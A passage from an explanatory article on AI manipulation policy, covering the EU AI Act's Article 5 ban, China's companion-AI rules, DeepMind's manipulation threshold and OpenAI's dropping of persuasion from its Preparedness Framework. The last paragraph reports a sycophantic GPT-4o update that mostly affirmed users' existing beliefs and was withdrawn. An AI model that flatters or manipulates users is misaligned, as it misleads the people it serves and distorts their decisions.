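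Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits harmful exploitation of weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies whether distorting behaviour is a system's objective or only its effect, which reduces the need to prove intent. But it might not help a customer who loses a few hundred pounds on an unsuitable bond, because a court could find that the harm was not significant.

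China's rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have prohibited emotional manipulation and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The reminder is close to a legal version of the session limit, and the evidence for it has the same gap.

Google DeepMind has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to track dangerous abilities in its models. King says the threshold targets models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. A threshold protects people only if tests can show when a model crosses it, and the human trials of Gemini 3 Pro were inconclusive.

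OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its similar Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework had originally listed persuasion among the risks that the company tracked before releasing a model. The revised version tracks only risks of severe harm that are, among other things, measurable, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse.

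Critics called this a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. The lack of visible effects on elections gives the decision some support. But a ban on campaigning doesn't cover a chatbot that sells savings bonds, and investigators can act only on misuse they detect. Ten days after publishing the revised framework, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that it soon had to withdraw. The old persuasion tests might well have missed that problem too, because they measured how well a model could change people's minds, and the updated model's replies mostly affirmed what people already believed.
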